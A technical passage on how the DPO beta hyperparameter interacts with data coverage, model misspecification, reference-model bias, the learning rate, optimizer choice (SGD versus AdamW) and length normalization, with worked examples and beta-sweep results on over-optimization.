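The smallest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, from one judge who preferred y₁ to y₂ and another who preferred y₂ to y₁. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. This is true of the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and also of (0, 0, 1), as the limit in which the first two stay equal while shrinking to zero. If the reference is uniform, these solutions have reverse KLs of 0.41 and 1.10 nats, and the reference itself, with a reverse KL of zero, has the same loss. If the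 reference gives y₃ a probability of only one in a million, moving all the probability to y₃ gives a reverse KL of 13.8 nats and still leaves the loss unchanged. No value of beta gives these solutions different losses, because beta multiplies a margin of zero in every case.

The contradictory labels are needed only to give the loss a finite minimum. With a single label, the same shift is possible at every value of the margin. IPO has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that its solution is not unique when the data omit a response that the model can produce.

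The loss therefore doesn't determine where the probability goes, which depends instead on the network and the optimizer. Rafailov and colleagues studied this in a small decision tree, where a recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of the sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss) to a single preference pair, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

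With all three methods, much of the probability moved to sequences outside the preference pair, often to just a few of them. The trends were similar at all three betas. For DPO, one run at β = 0.1 kept substantial probability on the chosen sequence, but results varied between runs with the same settings. This fits a loss with many equally good solutions. The experiment used a tree with one preference pair to exaggerate the shortage of data, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is in a language model.

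Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small beta might make matters worse. In a token-by-token reading of DPO, the value of a partial response depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never followed it in the data. Suppose the reference gives such a token a probability of 1 percent, and the model wrongly assigns it a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0. The value of the partial response is then β log(0.99 + 0.01e^{1/β}), which is 0.017 at β = 1 but 0.54 at β = 0.1. With a smaller beta, one overvalued token raises the value of the partial response much more. The tree experiment doesn't confirm this, since its results looked much the same at every beta.

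Probability that moves away from the responses in the data can go to better ones. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case in which the best response is missing from the data, but the model can infer its quality from related responses. Lowering the probability of both responses in a pair is then correct. However, the loss looks the same when the model infers wrongly, so it can't be used to detect the mistake.

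### Rewards the model cannot represent

The derivation of DPO assumes the model can represent any distribution over responses. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so changing one probability also changes others. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study what DPO learns in that case. They assume unlimited data with realistically noisy labels, which rules out the problem of unanimous labels.

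DPO provably picks, from the implicit rewards the model can represent, the one that minimizes the KL divergence between predicted and true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can represent the true reward, the weights don't matter and DPO finds the optimum of the penalized objective. If it can't, the result depends on which pairs were collected.

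Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\left(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\right), \qquad Z = e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1$$

The reference is uniform, at θ = 0. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Judges prefer the first with probability σ(1), and DPO matches this by setting βθ = 1. The rare comparisons involving the second response have almost no influence, so its probability falls.

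At β = 5, θ is 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. The expected reward drops from 2 to 1.94, and the model now favors the second-best response over the best. The penalized objective would have moved θ in the opposite direction, to about −0.1, and DPO would have moved it to about −0.09 if the data had contained equal numbers of all three comparisons.

Raising beta reduces the drift in this example, since θ = 1/β, but the model still moves in the wrong direction, and Gopalan and colleagues prove their result specifically for large betas. A better mix of comparisons would help more. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to make up for what the model cannot represent. In their language-model experiments, AuxDPO outperformed DPO on held-out preferences, which is indirect evidence that the problem affects real models, though we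 can't tell how much from a one-parameter example.

### Coverage, and what a small KL can hide

Another assumption concerns coverage, which is how well responses sampled from the reference represent those the trained model might give. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant for every possible model, while local coverage requires this only for models within a given reverse KL of the reference.

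"The Importance of Online Data" proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimum, while RLHF with fresh samples needs only local coverage. RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses from the current model, so the penalty applies as soon as the model starts giving responses that the reference would not. The DPO loss is computed only on the preference dataset, which may not contain those responses. A model can therefore fit the preferences closely and still have an infinite reverse KL from the reference.

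The divergence can be infinite only if the reference gives some response zero probability, and ordinary language models give every sequence some probability. But a long response can easily have a log-probability of −300 under the reference, and a model that always gave this response would have a divergence of 300 nats from the reference. Gopalan and colleagues also object that the proof shows only that a badly drifted model can fit the preferences, not that DPO would find it. The result is best read as showing that a fixed beta does not guarantee a small divergence.

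Raising beta doesn't constrain the model on responses outside the preference data, because beta acts only on the responses in the data. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a reverse KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it on samples from the model being trained. HyPO achieved a higher win rate than DPO on Reddit summaries, with a lower reverse KL.

Even when the measured KL is small, the trained model can greatly increase the probability of a response that the preference data don't cover. Suppose it gives 5 percent of its probability to a response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference, and leaves the proportions among all other responses unchanged. That response is now 50,000 times as likely, but the reverse KL is only 0.49 nats because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. If the preference data consist of 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference,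 the response has only a 2 percent chance of appearing in them, so the labels provide almost no information about its quality.

Huang and colleagues base their argument against KL penalties on this gap. The average of the ratio itself over the trained model's responses, about 2,500 in the example, determines how far errors in a learned reward can grow. They prove that the typical reward error on the trained model's responses is at most roughly the square root of this average times the error on the reference's responses, here a factor of 50. Unlike KL, the related chi-squared divergence tracks this average directly.

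They illustrate the consequences with four responses and n comparisons sampled from the reference. One response is safe, with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 1/2. Two are rare, each with a reference probability of 1/(2n). One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, with the assignment hidden from the learner. The fourth has a reward of 0 and the remaining probability.

With n = 10, about 12 percent of data sets contain neither rare response. Both hypotheses then fit the data equally well, and DPO may settle on the wrong one. If it does, at β = 0.1 the model gives 94 percent of its probability to the worthless rare response, and its expected reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference. A larger beta prevents this collapse but also keeps the model from concentrating on the safe response. The best beta, about 0.55, yields an expected reward of only 0.34, although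 always giving the safe response would yield 0.5.

Huang and colleagues show that DPO fails in this example for any beta up to 1/(2 log n), and they construct a more elaborate example in which it fails for every beta. Both examples are worst cases that assume an unlucky data set and an unlucky choice between hypotheses. Their alternative, χPO, adds the ratio to the log-ratio in the DPO loss. At the optimum, no probability can then grow by more than a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, instead of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11 instead of 22,000.

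### When the reference favors the rejected response

Raising beta can even make one problem worse. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.4. The first term on the right, the log of their ratio, is then about −3. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, the sum is about −2, so the optimal model still gives the rejected response about seven times as often as the chosen one. With the same reward difference, the chosen response becomes more likely only if beta is below about 1/3.

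*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the data. That is too strong as stated. According to an appendix to the paper, the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign, and the mismatch arises because the DPO loss keeps pushing the margin up without limit. This is the same problem as with unanimous labels, and it also affects pairs that meet the condition, since their optimal margin under the penalized objective is finite too. A positive right-hand side shows only that the penalized optimum ranks the pair as the label does.

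For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of pairs violated the condition. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the log-odds under the reference had a standard deviation of 46.7. At this β, an average of 0.20 implies a typical reward difference of 0.02, which in Bradley-Terry units would mean that judges split 50.5 to 49.5. The reward model's scores are probably on another scale, so the violations are mostly pairs in which the reference gives the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one. In many of these pairs, the chosen response may simply be longer, since each additional token lowers a response's total probability.

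Still, the large spread means that a large beta tends to preserve the reference model's ranking, including its mistakes. If the reference favors the rejected response by 50 nats, DPO has to build a margin of 50 before the model favors the chosen one. By then, the gradient factor σ(−βΔ) has fallen to 0.38 at β = 0.01, but to 0.007 at β = 0.1.

Yang and colleagues tested this by making the reference model worse. They fine-tuned it on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, which raised the share of violating pairs to between 53 and 60 percent. Starting from these references, DPO won 15 to 17 percent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after correction for length. Their method, which requires a larger margin where the reference gives the responses low probability, won 24 to 28 percent from the same starting points. All runs trained a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the comparison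 did not include DPO with a smaller beta, which, judging by the formula, would be the simplest remedy.

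## Setting beta together with the learning rate and optimizer

Lowering beta can make up for a reference model that favors the wrong responses only if it lets the trained model move further from that reference. Under plain gradient descent, a lower beta can make the model move less, because beta also scales every update.

### Beta as a multiplier of the update

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). The sigmoid shrinks as the model learns a pair, while the β in front stays fixed and scales every update. Before the first update, Δ is zero for every pair, so the derivative is −β/2, which is −0.05 at β = 0.1 and −0.005 at β = 0.01.

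Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. The initial gradient is proportional to beta, so dividing beta by ten makes the first SGD step ten times smaller, just as dividing the learning rate by ten would. Kruzhilov measured this relationship in August 2026 while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, and found that the initial gradient divided by beta varied by only about 2 percent over a twentyfold range of beta, from 0.0005 to 0.01.

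Every loss that depends on the model only through βΔ has this factor of β in its derivative with respect to the margin Δ. IPO instead pulls the margin toward a target of 1/(2β), and its derivative at the start of training is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the initial gradient larger. At β = 0.1 the derivative is −10, which is 200 times the DPO value of −0.05, so anyone who switches from DPO to IPO under SGD also has to lower the learning rate.

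### A beta sweep with plain SGD

Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs used SGD with a peak learning rate of 2e-4, batches of 24 pairs and six epochs. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here 33 million parameters. The run with the smallest beta hardly moved from the reference model, although on the standard reading of beta it should have ended furthest away. The final reverse KL was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01.

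To explain the peak in the middle, Kruzhilov considers a single pair and assumes that training effectively stops once the derivative with respect to the margin falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in a real run: the noise of random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the size of the derivative equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

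$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta^*) = \tau \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; 1 + e^{\beta\Delta^*} = \frac{\beta}{\tau} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If β is at most 2τ, the derivative is already within the tolerance before the first step, so the model learns nothing. Above 2τ, the stopping margin Δ* rises with β and then falls. It peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ, where it is about 0.28/τ. This follows from setting the derivative of Δ* with respect to β to zero, which gives ln v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/τ − 1, and so v ≈ 3.59. For much larger values of β, the margin declines roughly as ln(β/τ)/β.

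With a tolerance of τ = 6 × 10⁻⁴, the formula predicts no learning at β = 0.001 because the initial derivative, 0.0005, is already below τ. The predicted stopping margin peaks at about 464 for β = 0.00276, then falls to 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. The table compares the formula with a denser version of the sweep, with each run measured at the epoch where the model best separated chosen from rejected validation responses.

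| β | Stopping margin from the formula | Measured mean margin | Reverse KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no learning | 16 | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | no learning | 28 | 0.353 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.833 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.994 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.540 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.290 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.130 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.010 |

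The formula reproduces the rise and fall in the mean margin, but this is a weaker test than it looks because τ was estimated from the same sweep. Kruzhilov inferred τ from the position of the measured peak, which gives 5.99 × 10⁻⁴, while fitting the whole curve of mean margins gives 6.37 × 10⁻⁴. Near the peak, the predicted margins are about three times the measured averages. Kruzhilov treats the formula as an upper bound on the margin for one idealized pair, so only its shape should match the average over many pairs.

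The no-learning zone fits the results worst, because at β = 0.001, which is inside the zone, the model moved further from the reference than it did at β = 0.02. A simple calculation suggests that the runs with the smallest betas learned too slowly to finish in the available steps. At the start, an SGD step raises the mean margin by about the product of the learning rate, β/2 and the squared length of the margin's batch-averaged gradient. Kruzhilov measured that length at about 250, and the learning rates of all steps add up to 0.91. If the length stayed constant, the mean margin would reach 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28.

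A higher learning rate or more steps should therefore move such runs further from the reference model. In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves the beta at which drift peaks. The peak near 0.003 is specific to this setup and is not a general recommendation or a value to avoid.

Two runs on opposite sides of the drift peak can drift by about the same amount. The KL was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.84 at β = 0.005, but increasing the drift would require raising beta in the first run and lowering it in the second. The implicit reward margin, which trainers log, helps distinguish the two cases. It averaged 0.24 in the first run and 0.60 in the second, and only 0.03 at β = 0.001. If an SGD run ends with an implicit reward margin near zero and a loss still near its starting value of 0.693, lowering beta will probably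 slow training even more.

### What Adam cancels

Most DPO runs use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, rather than plain SGD. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then moves the parameter by the learning rate η times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

Since beta multiplies the whole gradient, it also multiplies m and √v. Writing m_h and v_h for the averages with beta taken out, the update is

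$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta\, m_h}{\beta\sqrt{v_h}+\varepsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{m_h}{\sqrt{v_h}+\varepsilon/\beta}, \qquad \beta_{\mathrm{crit}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{v_h}}$$

As a multiplier on the gradient, beta affects the step only through the term ε/β. This term reduces the step to 1/(1 + β_crit/β) of its full size, which is half when beta equals the critical value β_crit and 90 percent when beta is nine times that value. When beta is far below β_crit, the step is proportional to beta, as under SGD.

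Kruzhilov estimated the critical value from the gradient logs of two AdamW runs. It fell from 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ over the run for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, on HH-RLHF. Even with the largest of these estimates, a beta of 0.01 shrinks the step by only about 0.1 percent, so lowering beta within the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 barely shrinks AdamW's updates. The same reasoning applies to RMSprop, the optimizer in the original DPO paper, because it also divides by the root of an average squared gradient.

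Kruzhilov had to make beta extremely small to see the coupling under AdamW. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, using four values of beta and five seeds for each. The model clearly learned at a beta of 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁶, 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ the loss stayed near log 2 and the KL divergence stayed near zero.

The formula explains the first of these results better than the third. It predicts initial steps of about 1.5 percent of full size at β = 10⁻⁸, but about 60 percent at 10⁻⁶, which should have produced visible movement. One likely reason is that the estimate uses a root-mean-square gradient over all parameters. A few large gradients dominate that figure, so most parameters have gradients smaller than it and a higher critical beta than estimated.

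In the usual range, beta still affects AdamW's updates through the sigmoid, which sets how much each pair counts relative to the others. At a margin of 50, a pair has lost almost all its weight at β = 0.1 but keeps most of it at β = 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model hasn't learned yet when beta is larger, but keeps widening margins that are already large when beta is smaller, so the model drifts further. This fits the one-epoch Pythia runs by Rafailov and colleagues, in which the final KL depended clearly on beta.

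If βΔ stays well below 1 on nearly all pairs, their weights are close to one half, and lowering beta further changes almost nothing under AdamW. The drift then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Some settings weaken Adam's cancellation of beta. A larger ε raises the critical beta, and so does gradient clipping, which shrinks large gradients before Adam uses them. Adam also cannot cancel beta when the trainer adds another loss to DPO, such as a supervised loss on the chosen responses. Beta multiplies only the DPO part of the gradient, so lowering it gives the other loss more influence.

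### A loss that separates the two roles

Subtracting log 2 from the DPO loss and dividing by beta makes losses easier to compare between runs. Kruzhilov also proposes training on the result, which has the name centered softplus:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{c}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\log 2}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{c}}}{\partial\Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

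For a given beta, this loss ranks all models in the same order as the DPO loss, so it has the same minimizers. The derivative now starts at −1/2 whatever the beta. The learning rate alone sets the scale of the first step, and beta sets only how quickly a pair loses influence as its margin grows. Stopping at σ(−βΔ) = τ, with a tolerance below one half, gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$$

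Halving beta now doubles the stopping margin without the margin ever peaking, and there is no range of beta in which learning fails to start. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, a straight line, so widening the margin lowers the loss without limit. Kruzhilov found training less stable at β = 0 than at any positive value. As beta grows, the loss approaches a hinge that penalizes only pairs with a negative margin.

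Under SGD, the centered loss should produce the same updates as the standard loss if its learning rate is beta times as large, and Kruzhilov's experiments mainly confirm this algebra. On UltraFeedback, with four seeds, the two losses had length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates within about 1 point of each other at both β = 0.01 and β = 0.02. On HelpSteer3, with eight seeds, the win rates were 54.7 percent for the standard loss and 55.5 percent for the centered one, and no reported measure differed significantly. Kruzhilov claims no advantage for the centered loss over standard DPO with a retuned learning rate.

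Additional HelpSteer3 runs used the centered loss with Adam at a fixed learning rate of 1e-6. The runs at β = 0 and 0.002 drifted most and the run at β = 0.015 drifted least, consistent with the standard reading that a higher β reduces drift.

With AdamW and a beta in the usual range, the centered loss should make little difference, since the optimizer already removes the factor. It is more useful with SGD, with a very small beta, or alongside a second loss. SGD users can get the same separation without a new loss by keeping the product of beta and the learning rate constant. The runs with nearly equal losses described earlier did this, and the run with the smaller beta ended further from the reference in all four comparisons.

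### Whether a high beta restrains the model or pushes it

OpenAI's guide to its fine-tuning service, *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), describes a beta close to 2 as making the model conservative and a beta close to 0 as encouraging aggressive adaptation. Thinking Machines' documentation for its Tinker training service, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, also describes higher values as more conservative, although other published accounts of beta contradict this.

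He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the opposite account in *SP²DPO*, where they say that larger beta values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the model more tightly to the reference. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) also warns that a large beta can make updates too aggressive, but its evidence is thin. In a paraphrase detection task, β = 0.2 scored best at a fixed learning rate, but the differences were modest.

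Software documentation is also inconsistent. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now describes beta as controlling the strength of the preference signal, unlike the older version quoted earlier. EasyDeL, another open-source training library, combines both ideas in one entry, where beta controls deviation from the reference and higher values make training focus more on matching preferences.

The two accounts emphasize different factors of the same expression, βσ(−βΔ). OpenAI emphasizes the sigmoid, which becomes small at a smaller margin when beta is large. He and colleagues call β the scale and the sigmoid the saturation, but they base their description of a large beta on the scale.

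DPO weights each pair's gradient by β·σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the pair's log-ratio margin relative to the reference model. For a pair with Δ = 10, this weight is 0.005 at β = 0.01, 0.027 at β = 0.1 and 0.003 at β = 0.5. For any positive Δ, the weight is largest where the implicit reward margin, βΔ, is about 1.28. Raising beta therefore increases the weight while βΔ is below 1.28 and decreases it once βΔ is above. If Δ is negative, raising beta always increases the weight.

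Under SGD, both accounts can be correct for the same run, one early in training and the other late. A larger beta may increase drift from the reference model in a short run but reduce it in a long one. The left and right sides of the HelpSteer3 sweep table show these two cases.

With AdamW and a single beta in the usual range, beta affects training only through the saturation of the sigmoid factor. *LSC-DPO* (2026) also finds that this factor changes very differently over training at different betas. In most current runs, then, a higher beta tends to keep the model closer to the reference, but it doesn't cap the divergence.

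The claim that a larger beta produces stronger updates still holds at the start of training in He and colleagues' own method, which assigns each pair a separate beta between 0.03 and 0.3. Adam cancels a scaling factor only if all pairs share it, so a pair with a beta of 0.3 initially has ten times the influence of a pair with a beta of 0.03.

### Defaults and recent settings

The most common default for the standard loss, which sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens, is β = 0.1. Hugging Face and EasyDeL use it, as does PyTorch's loss function, whose documentation gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. Thinking Machines recommends starting at 0.1, with a lower learning rate than for supervised fine-tuning. In its guide, OpenAI recommends starting around 1 but sets β to 0.1 in the example code.

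*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a typical research setup: β = 0.1, AdamW, a peak learning rate of 5e-7, batches of 32 pairs and two epochs. Learning rates like this are too low for SGD, because Adam divides out the size of the gradient and so takes much larger steps at the same learning rate. Kruzhilov's SGD runs needed rates of 1e-4 or more.

Recent hyperparameter searches often include smaller betas. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-7B, and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its learning rates for DPO were 1e-7 or 3e-7, depending on the model.

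The strongest evidence for choosing beta and the learning rate together comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with every combination of three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) and three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6), and extended this grid where a model seemed to need it.

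At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which gives the better model an 85 percent chance of winning a comparison. The whole gain from DPO over the supervised starting model was 176 points, and the worst combinations ended below that model.

On the main data set, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, β = 0.01 gave the best average over all benchmarks at every model size. This was the lowest value tested, so the optimum may be lower still. The best learning rate for chat quality rose from the smallest model to the second smallest, then fell as the models grew larger.

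These settings didn't transfer reliably to other data. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared combinations on UltraFeedback, the one that had been best on Dolci was the worst for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Each combination had only one training seed, so some of the reversals may be noise. Still, a published pair of values is better used as the starting point for a search than as a final choice. Combining the beta from one recipe with the learning rate from another is even harder to justify.

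### Why some recipes use a beta of 5

Several recent open recipes set beta to 5, fifty times the common default. They don't hold the model fifty times as tightly. They divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|, before multiplying it by beta:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

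*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses this loss with β = 5, a learning rate of 1e-6, batches of 128 pairs and one epoch. Its search covered the learning rate and batch size but not beta. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that the released recipe for OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses β = 5 and batches of 128, with a learning rate of 2.5e-6, one epoch over 378,301 pairs, and AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁸.

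Other projects search for a good value of beta. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) sweeps beta and the learning rate for the length-averaged loss. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters and sweeps beta, the learning rate and the batch size for both versions of DPO.

When both responses have the same length, dividing a length-averaged beta by the number of tokens gives the equivalent ordinary beta. A length-averaged beta of 5 equals an ordinary beta of 0.05 at 100 tokens, about 0.017 at 300 tokens, and 0.005 at 1,000 tokens. These recipes therefore lie near the lower end of the usual range, and they loosen the constraint on long responses.

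Mixing up the two scales has large effects. With length averaging and 300-token responses, β = 0.1 would act like a beta of about 0.0003 on summed log-probabilities, and almost no pair would lose influence as its margin grew. With summed log-probabilities, β = 5 would cut a pair's sigmoid factor from 0.5 to 0.007 at a margin of only 1 nat.

SimPO, a DPO variant that averages log-probabilities over length, also needs a larger beta. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* searched values from 0.3 to 3 for it. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows by derivation that beta has the same two roles in a loss of this form, changing both the size of the gradient and the relative weight of the pairs. But the SimPO loss contains no reference model, so its beta cannot set a penalty for drifting from one.

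When the two responses differ in length, no single factor converts a beta for standard DPO into one for the length-averaged loss. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of −10, and the rejected response has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −20. The summed margin is −10 − (−20) = 10, so standard DPO treats the pair as learned. The length-averaged margin is −0.1 − (−0.05) = −0.05, so the length-averaged loss treats the same pair as slightly wrong and keeps trying to raise the margin. Switching losses therefore calls for a new search over both beta and the learning rate.

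## Running a beta sweep and reading quality against divergence

Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings on one data set can be the worst on another, so anyone training on new data usually has to search for a good beta. A beta sweep means training the same model several times with different betas. Plotting each resulting model's quality against its divergence from the reference shows whether a disappointing model drifted too little or too far.

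### Setting up the sweep

Successive betas should differ by a constant ratio, as in 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, because the optimal margin is proportional to 1/β. Everything else should stay the same, including the preference pairs, their order, the learning rate and the number of steps. With plain SGD, however, the learning rate should change so that its product with beta stays constant.

Every run should start from the same model. Continuing a finished run with a new beta would save compute, but the result may depend on the earlier beta. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) swept beta and scored the models on fixed capability probes, which compare the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Two training paths that ended at the same beta produced different scores.

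After training, the user samples responses from every model to the same held-out prompts and estimates the reverse KL. A judge then compares the responses with a fixed set of alternatives, such as human-written answers. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points between two models may be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 2,500 prompts.

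The usual horizontal axis is the square root of the KL. An idealized case shows why. Suppose the true rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting the responses by exp(r/β), as the exact optimum does, raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating beta gives

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

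When quality is plotted against the square root of divergence, a model that had learned the true reward perfectly would follow a straight line. A curve that flattens or turns down suggests the learned preferences have become a poor guide to quality.

### Sixty-three runs on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues ran the most detailed published sweep in their 2024 study of over-optimization. They trained Pythia models of three sizes at seven betas with each of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), for 63 runs in total. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries in batches of 128, or about 720 updates, with RMSprop and a learning rate of 5e-7. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the data set's human-written summaries, presented in random order.

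For all three losses, the final KL depended on beta, and the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. But many of the runs with small betas had peaked well before the end, so the curves do not show each run at its best.

IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO with the same beta, and it also over-optimized less. One likely reason is that IPO's loss pushes the margin back down once the margin exceeds the target.

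Model size mattered at least as much as the choice of loss function. At the same beta, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger ones, had lower win rates, and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. A beta tuned on a small model may therefore give a very different KL divergence on a large one.

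Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest why size has this effect. In RLHF, they could vary the sizes of the reward model and the trained model separately. With the same reward model, trained models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. Shrinking the reward model made the gold score peak at a lower KL. DPO uses one network as both the reward model and the trained model, so a smaller model probably also learns a less accurate reward.

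Response length explains only part of the over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter runs with a version of DPO that penalizes length. The penalty changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and over-optimization may have worsened. They suggest that models with little capacity, or little room to move from the reference, rely more on simple features of the data such as length.

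Rafailov and colleagues also repeated the sweep for DPO and SLiC with Google's newer Gemma-2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The same trends appeared, so they are not specific to Pythia or to summaries. All of these models are small by current standards, and the team had too little compute to test larger ones.

### A formula for the curve

Gao and colleagues had found a formula that fits the gold score in RLHF, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to their win rates. With d for the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b for two fitted constants, it reads

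$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The two papers write α and β for the constants, but this β has nothing to do with the coefficient in the DPO loss. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\ln d - b = 0 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \ln d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

If a/b is 2, the peak lies at d = e, or a KL of 7.4 nats. If a/b is 2.2, it lies at 11 nats. Because the peak depends exponentially on this ratio, a small error in the fit can shift the estimated peak a long way. Extrapolating from the rising part of the curve is therefore unreliable, and a sweep should include at least one beta small enough to push the model past the peak.

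The formula fits the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL itself. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the evidence supports using the square root of the KL more than it supports the logarithm. The formula and the quadratic in d give similar predictions near the peak, but their predictions differ far beyond it. The table shows the share of the peak gain that remains at other values of the KL, assuming both peak at the same point.

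| KL relative to the peak | Gain with d(a − b ln d) | Gain with d(a − bd) |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% | 75% |
| one half | 95% | 91% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| double | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 61% | 0% |

Under both formulas, stopping short of the peak lowers quality less than overshooting it by the same factor. When two betas score about the same, the one that ends at the lower KL is the safer choice.

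The formula's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. It also gives a gain of zero at d = 0, whereas a win rate starts at whatever the reference model achieves. Fitting the formula to win rates therefore requires subtracting the reference model's win rate first or adding a constant.

### Whether beta changes the curve or only the position on it

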